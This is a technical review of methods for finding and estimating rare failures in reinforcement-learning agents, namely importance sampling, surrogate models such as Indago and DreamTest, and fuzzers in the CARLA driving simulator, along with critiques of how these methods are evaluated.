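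$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x \frac{P(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)} - p^2\right)$$

A track with a real chance of a crash but a tiny *q(x)* has a huge term. If *q(x)* is zero, the estimate leaves out the crashes on that track no matter how many tests the tester runs.

The variance is smallest when *q(x)* is proportional to *P(x)√f(x)*. To approximate this, Uesato and colleagues draw an ordinary track and accept it for testing with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. The weight of a crash is then the average acceptance probability divided by the acceptance probability of its track. Only the relative risks matter, because doubling every predicted risk multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and leaves the weights unchanged.

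On the driving task, the method needed 750 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three in 95% of attempts, while random testing needed 11,000, about 14 times as many. The researchers had measured the true rate by running 5 million random episodes. This gain is much smaller than the 198-fold gain in finding a crash, because a search can stop at the first crash, but an estimate has to account for every kind of crash.

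Uesato and colleagues take the result as evidence that the predictor covered all the important failures, since the estimates would otherwise have scattered widely. That is a fair argument for someone who has repeated the estimate many times and knows the true rate. A tester with one series of 1,000 episodes has neither repeated estimates nor the true rate, and the poor predictor in the example usually gives a steady, reassuring but wrong result. The researchers also argue that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, but a uniform overestimate cancels out of the weights, so it doesn't help when the predictor ranks a track too low. Their other safeguard, which is better, is to run random testing alongside and use its estimate if it finds several failures. In the worst case this takes twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

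### Later tests of the predictor

In *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022), Vardhan and Sztipanovits tested the predictor independently on a learned braking controller. The car detects an obstacle 100 metres ahead and has to stop in time. In one version only its speed varies, and in the other the road also has a patch with different friction. The researchers compared the predictor with a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model that describes past failures as a few clusters and generates new tests from them. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find a failure.

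| Method | Speed varies | Speed and road vary |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 10,738 | 22,252 |
| Predictor | 6 | 36 |
| Gaussian mixture | 3,991 | 4 |
| Both, taking turns | 3 | 5 |

The predictor again beat random testing by a wide margin, but Vardhan and Sztipanovits found that its quality varied greatly depending on how training went. Reinforcement learning does not improve a policy steadily, so a recent version can have different weaknesses from the final one. Uesato and colleagues had likewise seen the failure rate rise and fall between successive versions in their humanoid task. The combined method handles this better because it adds newly found failures to the mixture. The first version of the braking task is a weak test, though, because its rare failures may simply be the runs with the fastest approach. A tester would need to check whether any controller could have stopped in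 those runs.

### Estimating failure rates since then

Other methods learn where to sample by running tests on the finished system, which can take many runs. *Transfer Importance Sampling* (2022) lists driving studies, most of which needed more runs for this step than for the estimate itself. One lane-change test, for example, used 30,000 runs for this step and 12,000 for the estimate. Uesato and colleagues avoid most of these extra runs by using the training log.

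Their method also changes only the track, so each episode has one weight. If a search chooses a disturbance at every step, the weight is the product of the ratios at all the steps. Over 100 steps, a ratio of 1.1 at each step gives a weight of nearly 14,000, and a ratio of 0.9 gives one below 0.0001. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) limits this variation by learning which disturbances are dangerous in which state. They simulated a car with a rule-based controller approaching a pedestrian, where about 6 episodes in 100,000 end in a collision. With 50,000 episodes, their estimate was off by 9% on average, compared with 28% for random testing. The chicane problem also occurred in their pendulum task, where an older method learned to produce falls to one side only and its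 estimates were 54% too low on average.

A partial remedy is to draw some tests without using the predictor, as He, Tian and colleagues (2026) do in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. If one test in ten comes from the ordinary distribution, no weight can exceed 10. Every kind of crash then has some chance of being tested, but the variance can still be as high as in the example above, where the chicanes have a weight of 10. He and colleagues used weighted tests to estimate the failure rates of two robots. For an arm picking up a banana, the weights were so uneven that 50 trials gave about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones.

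Most recent crash-rate estimates for driving concern systems that were not trained with reinforcement learning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system built from separate modules. They made dangerous manoeuvres by the surrounding simulated traffic more frequent and corrected for this with importance sampling. From about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, they estimated 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The estimate excludes perception errors, because the software received the true positions of other road users. The system was also an easy case for the method, because random testing would produce a crash about every 330 miles, compared with about every 330,000 miles for a system as safe as a human driver.

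Commercial software can be much harder to make fail. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, added noise to a driverless truck's estimate of the position of a car cutting in ahead of it. In 2,000 random runs the truck never hit the car, so by the 3/*n* rule its failure rate under that noise is probably below 0.15%. A search that used reinforcement learning then caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. Another search, based on a model that generates noise patterns, caused nine collisions in 300 runs, and the truck's brakes could not have prevented four of them. Neither search's collision rate is an estimate of the truck's failure rate, and Warner and colleagues do not convert them into one.

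A learned driving policy's own uncertainty may replace the log of weaker versions. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) measures how much a policy's outputs vary when parts of its network are randomly switched off. Across 113,000 simulated drives, 1% of the tenth with the lowest uncertainty failed, compared with 15% of the tenth with the highest. A simple formula fitted on training maps converted uncertainty into accurate failure probabilities on new maps. Failures were common in this experiment, so it does not show how well uncertainty predicts failures for an agent that fails once in 100,000 drives.

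## Automated parking: predicting failures before simulating them

In the race-track experiments, Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to choose among randomly drawn tracks. A search can also use a predictor to construct tests. It repeatedly changes a configuration, keeps the changes that raise the predicted risk, and runs the simulator only on the result. A predictor used this way is called a surrogate model because it replaces the simulator during most of the search.

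*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) introduces a tool of this kind, called Indago, and tests it on a simulated car that parks itself. Several later studies reuse the parking task and published training log, so surrogates can be compared on the same problem.

### The parking task

The simulated car park has two rows of ten slots. Twenty-four numbers define a test: the number of the target slot, the car's starting heading, the two coordinates of its starting position, and a 1 or 0 for each of the 20 slots showing whether it holds a parked car. In one example, the car starts in the middle of the car park and must reach slot 20, with other cars parked in slots 3, 5, 6, 8 and 13.

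The agent controls the car's steering and throttle. At each step it loses reward in proportion to the car's distance from the target. It receives a bonus for reaching the slot and a large penalty for hitting a parked car. An episode fails if the car hits something, or if time runs out before the car is in the slot and facing the right way. The oracle therefore counts a collision and a slow manoeuvre equally as failures, although only the collision does damage.

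Validity rules keep the target slot empty and the starting position inside a fixed area, so that the car has room to manoeuvre. Biagiola and Tonella also checked validity after the search by training the agent further on the layouts it had failed, and it learned to complete all of them. This is better evidence of validity than any rule about distances, because it shows that some policy can park in each of these layouts.

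### Indago: searching on a classifier's score

The parking agent trained for 8,789 episodes, and the log records each layout and whether the agent failed. Indago uses this data to train a classifier, a small neural network that takes the 24 numbers describing a layout and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. For parking, Biagiola and Tonella left out the first half of the log, because early in training the agent acts almost at random and fails even in easy layouts.

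Failures are so rare in the rest of the log that a network could reach high accuracy by predicting success every time. To prevent this, the training procedure gives every episode of class *c* the weight

$$W_c = \frac{N}{2\,n_c}$$

where *N* is the number of episodes and *n_c* the number in that class. In a log of 5,000 episodes with 100 failures, each failure counts 25 and each success about 0.51, so the two classes have equal influence.

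The resulting classifier is weak. On episodes held back from training, only 24% of the layouts it marked as failures had failed, and it caught only 17% of the failures. Biagiola and Tonella argue that it can still guide a search, which only requires the direction in which to change a layout.

Indago uses saliency to choose that direction. It calculates how strongly a small change in each of the 24 numbers would affect the score, picks the number with the largest effect, and moves it the way that raises the score. For example, the trained agent may park successfully in slot 20, beside a car in slot 19, when it starts facing the slot. If the heading has the largest effect, the search turns the agent's car round, and the agent may then fail to line it up in time.

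Indago makes these changes using either hill climbing or a genetic algorithm. Both searches can start from random layouts or from layouts in which the agent failed during training. A parking search runs for five seconds and returns its highest-scoring layout. The agent drives in the simulator only after the search ends. Biagiola and Tonella ran 100 searches to get 100 tests, and repeated the experiment ten times.

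They also tested two other agents. Humanoid is a two-legged robot that must walk for 300 steps without falling. Each test sets 47 starting positions and velocities of its joints. DonkeyCar is a simulated car that drives from camera images and fails if it leaves the road. Each test is a list of 12 instructions for building the road. The table gives the average number of failures in 100 tests. Both Indago searches used saliency and started from training failures.

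| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of many random candidates, as in the race-track search | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replaying training failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Biagiola and Tonella report that Indago with hill climbing finds an average of 50% more failures across the three tasks than the older method of ranking random candidates. In parking, however, both methods found 13. The genetic algorithm found twice as many parking failures, but they were nearly all alike. Biagiola and Tonella grouped the failing layouts into clusters and calculated the entropy, which is 0% if every failure falls into one cluster and 100% if the failures are spread evenly. The entropy was 2% for the genetic algorithm and 93% for hill climbing, which they prefer for its variety.

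As the bottom row shows, rerunning the layouts in which the agent had failed during training, apart from the earliest ones, produced more parking failures than either of Indago's searches. Biagiola and Tonella respond that replaying can only reproduce what is already in the log, and that the new failures complement the old ones. To support this, they grouped the failures into clusters and measured purity, which is high when each cluster contains mostly old or mostly new failures. In parking, purity was 82% for the genetic algorithm's layouts, which supports their argument, but only 60% for hill climbing. With 31 old failures and 13 new ones, a complete mixture would score about 58%, so hill climbing mostly found layouts similar to those in the log.

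Replaying logged failures works poorly when the log contains few of them. In another experiment, Biagiola and Tonella trained a parking agent without any parked cars, which left only 17 failures in the usable part of the log. Replaying them produced one failure in 100 tests, and Indago, now starting from random layouts, found three. Because there were so few failures to learn from, they also tried a surrogate that predicts how close an episode came to failing. For DonkeyCar, they measured closeness by the car's largest distance from the centre of the road, and the search found 10 failures instead of 3. For parking, they used the length of the episode, which brought no improvement, perhaps because a long episode can simply mean that the car started far from its slot.

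### More varied tests and better predictors

To find more varied failures, *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) adds a second goal to the search. Its tool, Indago-Nexus, scores each layout on its predicted chance of failure and on its distance from the tests already selected. From the layouts that no other layout beats on both scores, it picks the best compromise, where improving one score slightly would make the other much worse.

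In a typical parking run, Indago-Nexus found 10 failures, compared with 14.5 for Indago's genetic algorithm, but its failures fell into 7 clusters of driving behaviour instead of 5. An engineer looking for separate faults would probably prefer the shorter list. On DonkeyCar, the median number of clusters was 5.5 for Indago-Nexus and 3 for Indago. However, the middle half of the Indago-Nexus runs differed by up to 6 clusters, so a single run is weak evidence of how many clusters it usually finds.

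Bartlett and colleagues also tried a version that always picks the layout with the highest failure score from the same set. In parking, relying more on the classifier in this way found fewer failures, only about 7 in 4 clusters. This is likely because a search for the highest score also finds layouts that the classifier rates as dangerous but where the agent parks without trouble.

Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology replaced the classifier and kept the genetic algorithm. *XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Ramai, 2025) used XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Its precision (the share of predicted failures that were real) was 44%, compared with 10% for Indago's classifier on the same data. But in 50 tests, the search found only 18% more failures (17.7 instead of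 15.0).

*Surrogate Reloaded* (Braszczyński, 2025) represents each layout as an image of 4 by 10 cells showing the parked cars, the target and the starting position. An image-recognition network trained on these images led the search to 25.8 failures, compared with the same baseline of 15.0. Braszczyński found that the usual classification scores were a poor guide to how well a network would do in a search, and that loss on unseen data was a better guide. This fits Ramai's result, because precision on logged layouts measures how well a model handles ordinary tests, while a search pushes it towards extreme ones. Both theses compare their new models with a less thoroughly tuned classifier, which favours the new models.

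### DreamTest: simulating the episode inside a learned model

All these surrogates predict an episode's outcome directly from its starting layout. They don't use what happened during the logged episodes, although the log usually records every observation, action and reward. Researchers at the universities of Limerick and Ottawa developed DreamTest, which uses these records to train a world model. The model then predicts how an episode would unfold from a new layout, without running the simulator. The researchers call this an imagined rollout.

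To start the rollout, a network converts the 24 numbers into an internal state. The model predicts the agent's next action from this state, having learned to copy the actions in the log. It combines the state, the action and the layout to calculate the next state. A random component allows the same layout to produce different rollouts. The model then repeats the process from the new state.

At every step *t*, the model also outputs the probability *dₜ* that the episode ends at this step, if it has lasted that long, and a failure prediction *yₜ*, which estimates how likely the episode is to be a failure if it ends here. Training adjusts *yₜ* only at the last step of each logged episode, because an episode in progress has neither failed nor succeeded. The prediction therefore means little at steps where the episode is unlikely to end, so DreamTest gives it less weight there.

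The probability that the episode continues beyond step *t* is

$$S_t = (1-d_1)(1-d_2)\cdots(1-d_t), \qquad S_0 = 1$$

so the probability that it ends exactly at step *t* is *Sₜ₋₁dₜ*. If the rollout stops after *T* steps, its score is

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} S_{t-1}\,d_t\,y_t + S_T\,y_T$$

The last term assigns any remaining probability to the final step, so the weights add up to one. DreamTest runs several rollouts for each layout and averages their scores.

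In an invented three-step episode, the car sets off at step 1, squeezes past a parked car at step 2 and turns into the slot at step 3.

| Step | *dₜ* | Chance of reaching the step | Weight | *yₜ* | Weight × *yₜ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.36 + 0.09 left over | 0.3 | 0.135 |

Most of the score of 0.56 comes from step 2, where the episode may well end, probably in a collision. Using only the highest failure prediction, 0.9, would ignore the good chance that the car gets past, while using only the last one, 0.3, would ignore the possible collision at step 2. If a second rollout of the same layout scored 0.20, the average would be 0.38.

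### Judging a ranking by its precision-recall area

A search uses these scores to rank layouts, so the researchers measured how close the failures were to the top of the ranking, using the area under the precision-recall curve. As a tester works down the ranking, recall is the share of all failures found so far, and precision is the share of tests run so far that failed. Suppose that two of ten layouts fail, and they rank first and fourth. Precision is 1 at the first failure and 2/4 at the second. The average of these values, 0.75, is a common estimate of the area. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and a random ranking of a large set of tests has an area equal to the failure rate.

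On the logged parking outcomes, DreamTest's area was 0.156, compared with 0.074 for Indago's classifier and 0.026 for a random ranking. DreamTest's result depended heavily on the scoring rule. Its area fell to 0.039 when each rollout was scored by its highest failure prediction and to 0.062 when scored by its last.

Playing out the whole episode also helped. The area fell to 0.126 when rollouts stopped halfway and to 0.041 when they stopped after a single step. The researchers then replaced the rollouts with a simple classifier trained on the world model's internal description of each layout. The area fell from 0.156 to 0.121 in parking and from 0.393 to 0.177 on DonkeyCar, but it hardly changed on Humanoid. Their explanation is that a Humanoid test sets the robot's starting posture, which largely determines whether it falls, while whether a car fails depends on how it later handles the road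 or the parked cars.

The rollouts are only approximate. On DonkeyCar, the imagined car sometimes keeps driving past the point where the real one crashed, which pushes all the scores towards zero. The layouts can still be ranked correctly despite such errors, and the search needs only the ranking. Estimating a failure rate by importance sampling would also require accurate relative risks. Failures make up a larger share of the model's training data than of the log, so its scores are not probabilities.

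### Out-of-date labels and replayed failures

*DreamTest* identifies two threats in earlier evaluations, out-of-date labels and replayed failures, and both affect these tasks. Earlier studies assumed the logged labels were correct when evaluating predictors. To check the labels, the researchers reran 4,547 of the logged parking layouts with the final agent. The agent succeeded in 71 layouts where the log recorded a failure and failed in 20 where the log recorded a success, which lowered the failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4%.

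Only 2% of the labels changed, but about 60% of the failures were out of date because the log contained so few, about 118 in these layouts. This fits Indago's replay experiment, in which 31 of 100 old failures occurred again. With the new labels, the area under the precision-recall curve in parking fell to 0.120 for DreamTest and 0.061 for Indago's classifier, so DreamTest stayed ahead.

On Humanoid, 439 failures became successes and 406 successes became failures. These changes may have little to do with learning, since Biagiola and Tonella report that the Humanoid and DonkeyCar simulators don't give the same result every time. They ran each test in those simulators ten times and counted it as a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of the runs. DreamTest ran each layout once and acknowledges that such labels are noisy.

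A replayed failure is a logged failure that the search returns unchanged because no change to it raises its score. To avoid counting these known failures as discoveries, the DreamTest researchers count only novel failures, whose configurations match no failure in the log after every number is rounded to four decimal places.

When the researchers combined their own surrogate with a genetic algorithm, 50 DonkeyCar tests produced 36.8 failures on average, of which 33.0 were exact copies from the log. By raw count, this search would have looked three times as good as simple ranking, which found 12.2 novel failures. Indago's 42 DonkeyCar failures also came from a genetic algorithm that started from training failures, so many of them may have been copies too. The researchers suggest that an accurate surrogate makes the problem worse, because it identifies the area around a known failure so reliably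 that the search stays there.

The novelty rule is lenient, since a layout counts as novel if the car's heading differs from that in a known failure by a thousandth of a turn. The researchers therefore also clustered the failures by the agent's behaviour and counted how many clusters each method reached. That count depends on how finely the failures are divided, so they repeated the comparison for every total from 2 to 40 clusters. Earlier studies, including the one by Bartlett and colleagues, used an algorithm to choose a single total. In parking, DreamTest reached the most clusters at almost every setting. On DonkeyCar, several rivals did better when the failures were divided into few clusters, and DreamTest did better when there were many.

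### Failures found in 50 simulated tests

In the main comparison, each method could run up to 50 tests in the simulator. The researchers paired DreamTest and five simpler surrogates with the same search algorithms, and averaged the scores of ten separately trained models of each kind. The table shows the average number of novel failures over ten runs, with the best search algorithm for each surrogate. The failure rates come from rerunning logged configurations with the final agent.

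| Task | Failure rate | DreamTest | Best rival surrogate | Random testing | *p*-value, DreamTest against rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1.4% | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.5 | 0.019 |
| Humanoid | 6.6% | 21.5 | 17.6 | at most 4 | 0.10 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.8% | 12.2 | 6.8 | below 1 | 0.005 |

Indago-Nexus found 5.7 novel parking failures, while MDPFuzz, a fuzzer that runs every candidate in the simulator, found fewer than one in the same number of tests.

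Even in the best parking search, 71% of the tests found no new failures. Failures are so rare that a ranking can be far better than chance even if most of the layouts at the top don't fail. DreamTest ranks 3,000 layouts, and a random pool of that size would contain about 42 failures at a failure rate of 1.4%. The top 50 contained 6.6 novel failures on average, roughly nine times what random testing should find, but the ranking missed most of the failures in the pool. Hill climbing found 14.5 because it starts from known failures and alters them. The surrogate also had little to learn from, since the parking log contained 132 failures and many were out of date.

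DreamTest's advantage over the best competing method is less certain in some environments than in others. On Humanoid, a difference as large as 21.5 against 17.6 could easily arise by chance in ten runs. In parking, the best competing method was Indago's classifier with a genetic algorithm. DreamTest found slightly fewer failures with the same algorithm, 10.1 against 11.2, though this difference could also be due to chance. Its significant advantage in parking therefore depends on using hill climbing. On DonkeyCar, however, hill climbing found only 4.7 novel failures and ranking worked best, so a tester with a new agent wouldn't know in advance which search to use.

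The surrogates also performed poorly on new kinds of layout, where the target slots were missing from the training data. DreamTest's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.067 and one of the simpler surrogates scored 0.058, but this difference was not significant either.

### What random testing would find

In parking, random testing found about as many failures as its failure rate predicts. Fifty tests at 1.4% should produce 0.7 failures, and it found 0.5. In DonkeyCar, where the failure rate is 12.8%, fifty random roads should produce about 6.4 failures, and only about one run in 1,000 should produce none, but random testing found fewer than one novel failure per run. Duplicates are unlikely to explain the gap, because a random road is very unlikely to match one in the log to four decimal places.

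The researchers do not explain the gap. Perhaps the random roads were easier than those in the log. Biagiola and Tonella also found only one failure in 100 random DonkeyCar tests, which is consistent with this. DreamTest's advantage over random testing depends on how often random roads lead to failures. If the rate is 12.8%, DreamTest finds about twice as many failures as random testing, and the best rival's 6.8 is hardly better than chance. If the rate is 1% or 2%, DreamTest finds at least twelve times as many.

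In parking too, random testing can beat DreamTest when the two are compared on computing time. Training one world model for this task takes about 20 minutes, so ten take more than three hours if they are trained one after another, and a hill-climbing search takes another 30 to 60 minutes. Random testing would need about 1,040 episodes to find 14.5 failures. Ramai puts a parking test at about 40 seconds, so those episodes would take about 11.5 hours, compared with roughly four for DreamTest. If a test took less than about 14 seconds, random testing would be faster. DreamTest's models can be reused for later searches on the same agent without retraining, but they become out of date once the agent trains further.

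## City driving in the CARLA simulator: fuzzing methods compared

Indago and DreamTest run the simulator only on configurations that a learned predictor has selected, whereas fuzzing runs it on every candidate and uses the results to choose the next ones. The technique comes from software testing, where a fuzzer takes a valid input (the seed), makes a small random change such as flipping a bit, and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes, the fuzzer reports the input. If it executes code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the input to its pool of seeds and changes it again later.

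A neural network runs the same code on every input, so code coverage can't show whether a test of a driving agent has reached something new. Fuzzers for learned agents therefore need another measure of novelty, and they differ mainly in which one they use. Several developers tested their fuzzers in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving with intersections, traffic lights and other vehicles.

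### How MDPFuzz chooses its tests

Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) presented MDPFuzz, a black-box fuzzer for agents that make a series of decisions, whether or not they learned by reinforcement learning. They first checked whether a strange decision is a useful sign of failure. In 1,000 CARLA runs of 100 steps each, they forced the car to steer hard left or right at randomly chosen steps. One forced step per run never caused a collision, and forcing half the steps caused one in only 11.5% of runs. MDPFuzz therefore counts only collisions as failures. It also changes only the starting configuration, because a change mid-drive can produce a scene that could not have followed from the previous one.

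In CARLA, the configuration consists of the positions and headings of 100 vehicles, including the agent's own car. Two hours of random testing fill the pool, and MDPFuzz then repeats these steps for 12 hours:

1. It picks a configuration from the pool, favouring those where a small change has a large effect on the agent's reward.
2. It adds a little random noise to the vehicles' positions and headings. CARLA rejects abnormal placements.
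3. The agent drives from the new start, while MDPFuzz records the states and the total reward.
4. If the car collides with a vehicle or a building, MDPFuzz reports a failure.
5. If the car does not collide, MDPFuzz adds the new configuration to the pool, provided that the reward was lower than for the original or the drive passed through unfamiliar states.

For the first step, MDPFuzz runs each configuration *s* in the pool a second time with a small change Δ and compares the total rewards *r*:

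$$E(s) = \frac{|r(s) - r(s+\Delta)|}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

If a change of size 0.5 lowers the reward from 80 to 60, the configuration scores 40. If the same change lowers the reward only to 79, the configuration scores 2, and MDPFuzz picks it one twentieth as often.

The reward rule in the last step works like hill climbing. As long as the reward penalises dangerous driving, each test that enters the pool for its low reward tends to be slightly closer to a crash than the one it came from. The second rule is meant to stop the search from staying in one place. For a drive through the states *x₀* to *xₙ*, MDPFuzz calculates

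$$d = p(x_0)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_{i-1},\,x_i)}{p(x_{i-1})}$$

where *p(xᵢ)* is the density of earlier states around *xᵢ*, and *p(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)* is the density of earlier pairs of successive states. Each ratio measures how usual it is for the second state to follow the first. The densities come from two Gaussian mixtures, the kind of model that Vardhan and Sztipanovits used to describe past failures. A drive counts as unfamiliar if *d* is below 0.01, and MDPFuzz then updates the mixtures so that similar drives look familiar from then on. The calculation takes about a quarter of a second however many drives the fuzzer has seen, while comparing a new drive with 1,000 stored ones takes 54 seconds.

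The first CARLA agent that Pang and colleagues tested had won the camera-only track of a CARLA driving competition. In 12 hours, MDPFuzz ran about 3,500 tests on it and found 162 collisions on average. In one collision, the car accelerates from a standstill without turning and hits a fence five seconds later. Pang and colleagues argue that all these tests are valid because the agent's car starts at rest and the surrounding traffic will not run into it, so an agent that stayed still would never crash. They report that MDPFuzz found far fewer collisions when they switched off the familiarity rule.

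### A replication without the coverage guidance

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, checked this last result and found serious bugs in the published code. In a game where several agents have to avoid one another, the pool stored the situations at the end of each episode instead of the start, so later tests often began next to a crash. In a walking task, about 20% of the mutations changed nothing. The code also capped every ratio at 1, unlike the published formula. With the cap, *d* can only shrink as a drive goes on, so longer drives tend to look unfamiliar even when they aren't.

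The researchers first repaired the original code and compared MDPFuzz with a plain fuzzer that lacks the familiarity rule. The plain fuzzer found more failures on all four original tasks except CARLA. They then rewrote both fuzzers from the published description, added three tasks and a random baseline, and ran 5,000 tests with each method. In this second comparison, the plain fuzzer never found fewer failures than MDPFuzz, and it found 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task. On most tasks, MDPFuzz took longer to calculate familiarity than to run the tests, though this mattered little in CARLA, where the simulation itself is slow.

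The formula probably explains why the guidance adds so little. It multiplies about 100 ratios of densities, and a density can be greater than 1. If the ratios average 2, the product exceeds 10²⁹, and if they average one half, it is practically zero. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most values of *d* were close to zero or infinite, so the threshold of 0.01 could be raised a hundredfold with little effect. Twenty combinations of the other two settings made no consistent difference either.

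The plain fuzzer still beat random testing on six of the seven tasks, so favouring sensitive configurations and lower rewards helps. On the seventh task, landing a spacecraft, all three methods found about the same number of failures. That task had by far the lowest failure rate, about 0.5%, so fuzzing may have little advantage over random testing when failures are rare.

### Other ways to recognise a new test

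CureFuzz replaces the density estimate with a measure of curiosity. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, use two small neural networks that take a state as input. The first has random weights that never change, so its output means nothing. The second trains to reproduce that output on every state the fuzzer meets. It becomes accurate on kinds of states it has seen often and stays inaccurate on the rest, so its average error over a drive measures how new the drive is. CureFuzz picks configurations with a probability proportional to

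$$E(s) = e^{-\alpha r} + e^{\beta i} + \gamma v$$

where *r* is the total reward, *i* is this error, and *v* is how far the final state moves when the start changes slightly. The constants α, β and γ set the weight of each part. Analysing a CARLA drive takes CureFuzz 0.008 seconds, compared with 0.855 for MDPFuzz.

SeqDivFuzz is designed to save simulator time. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network compares the current drive with a sample of reference drives while the test is running, and SeqDivFuzz stops the test early if the drive looks too similar to them. But a drive that begins like earlier ones may still end in a new kind of crash, which stopping early would miss.

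Quality-diversity search uses a description of behaviour chosen by the tester. For the spacecraft, *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* uses a 50 by 50 grid defined by the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. The MAP-Elites algorithm keeps only the lowest-reward test in each cell and mutates those tests. A test that produces a new behaviour therefore survives even if its reward is high, but one that repeats a known crash survives only if its reward is lower than that of the test already in its cell. A variant called Novelty Search ignores reward and looks only for new behaviour.

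In that study, which did not include CARLA, MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing on all three tasks, from 12% more in a taxi game to about three times as many with the spacecraft. Novelty Search was inconsistent. On a walking robot, it found between 20% fewer and 90% more failures than random testing, depending on which two numbers described the robot's behaviour.

In *Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) generate tests with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. The model first learns what normal test configurations look like, which helps keep its tests realistic. Further training then rewards it for configurations that lead the agent to an unfamiliar final state. As He and colleagues point out, this reward ignores everything that happens before the final state.

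### Six methods on one driving agent

Each method had performed well in its developers' experiments. In July 2026, Kang and colleagues compared the five fuzzers and random testing under the same conditions. The driving agent was Roach, a reinforcement learning agent with 1.5 million weights that failed 7.2% of 1,000 random tests. Each configuration had 66 numbers, including those for the start and end of the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles, and the methods could change 63 of them. Every method started from 100 configurations and ran for 12 hours, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times.

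The last two columns of the table give the number of groups that a clustering algorithm found among the failing configurations and among the failing drives. All figures except the standard deviations are averages.

| Method | Tests | Unique crashes | Standard deviation | Share of tests that crashed | Kinds of configuration | Kinds of drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 1,909 | 291 | 160 | 15.2% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
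| Quality-diversity search | 2,175 | 195 | 133 | 9.0% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Diffusion-based generator | 2,380 | 188 | 18 | 7.9% | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Random testing | 2,377 | 157 | 7 | 6.6% | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| CureFuzz | 2,217 | 140 | 58 | 6.3% | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2,067 | 77 | 52 | 3.8% | 10.0 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found 85% more crashes than random testing on average, but its results varied so much that five runs are too few to be sure of the difference. MDPFuzz ranks first in the paper's statistical tests, but these evidently pool CARLA with two simpler tasks. With five pairs of runs, the test cannot produce a two-sided *p*-value below 0.0625, so the CARLA result could not have been significant by itself. The diffusion-based generator's lead over random testing is much smaller, at 31 crashes, but better supported because each method's results varied little between runs.

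In CARLA, MDPFuzz found more crashes than random testing because its tests failed more than twice as often. It ran the fewest tests of any method there, at about 23 seconds each compared with 18 for random testing. Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's success largely to its speed, which does not fit these results but does fit one of the simpler tasks, a walking robot, where MDPFuzz ran four times as many tests as CureFuzz. The version of MDPFuzz they tested is also probably close to the plain fuzzer, since they cite the replication study as their reason for using an updated version and describe its guidance as lightweight.

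That may be one reason why the order differs from earlier results. In the CureFuzz paper, CureFuzz found 295 crashes of a CARLA agent, the diffusion-based generator 158 and the original MDPFuzz 120. That paper also used a different agent and a different definition of a crash. The way CureFuzz retires seeds may also have hurt its results. On the walking robot, it began with 1,000 seeds and found exactly 1,000 crashes in every run, and Kang and colleagues report that it ran out of seeds within eight hours.

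Random testing came fourth in CARLA and second on both simpler tasks. Roach, the driving agent tested in CARLA, fails often, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the methods would perform on agents that fail once in 10,000 drives.

### What counts as a unique and valid crash

The 291 crashes include both collisions and drives in which the car failed to reach its destination within 200 steps, and the paper does not report the two separately. A car that waits too long at a junction therefore counts as a crash. Pang and colleagues' validity argument does not hold under this definition, because an agent that stayed where it was to avoid a collision would also count as a crash.

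The definition of a "unique" crash is just as generous, since two crashes count as different if either the starting configuration or the car's path differs. A random change to any of 63 numbers almost always makes a new configuration, so nearly every crash is unique. Kang and colleagues defend the rule with the example of a car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions, once because it misjudged the distance and once because it reacted too slowly. This can happen, but the crash count does not show how often. The rule benefits fuzzers like MDPFuzz, which keep the near miss that led to a crash in the pool and can mutate it again to get another crash of the same kind.

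To exclude impossible tests, Kang and colleagues ran a second driving agent, CaRL, and counted a crash by Roach only if CaRL completed the same task. CaRL failed only 2.5% of random tests. Its success on a task shows that the task was possible, which is good evidence that Roach was at fault. The check misses faults that both agents share. For example, if both pull out in front of an approaching van and crash, the check discards the test as invalid, although a careful driver would have waited.

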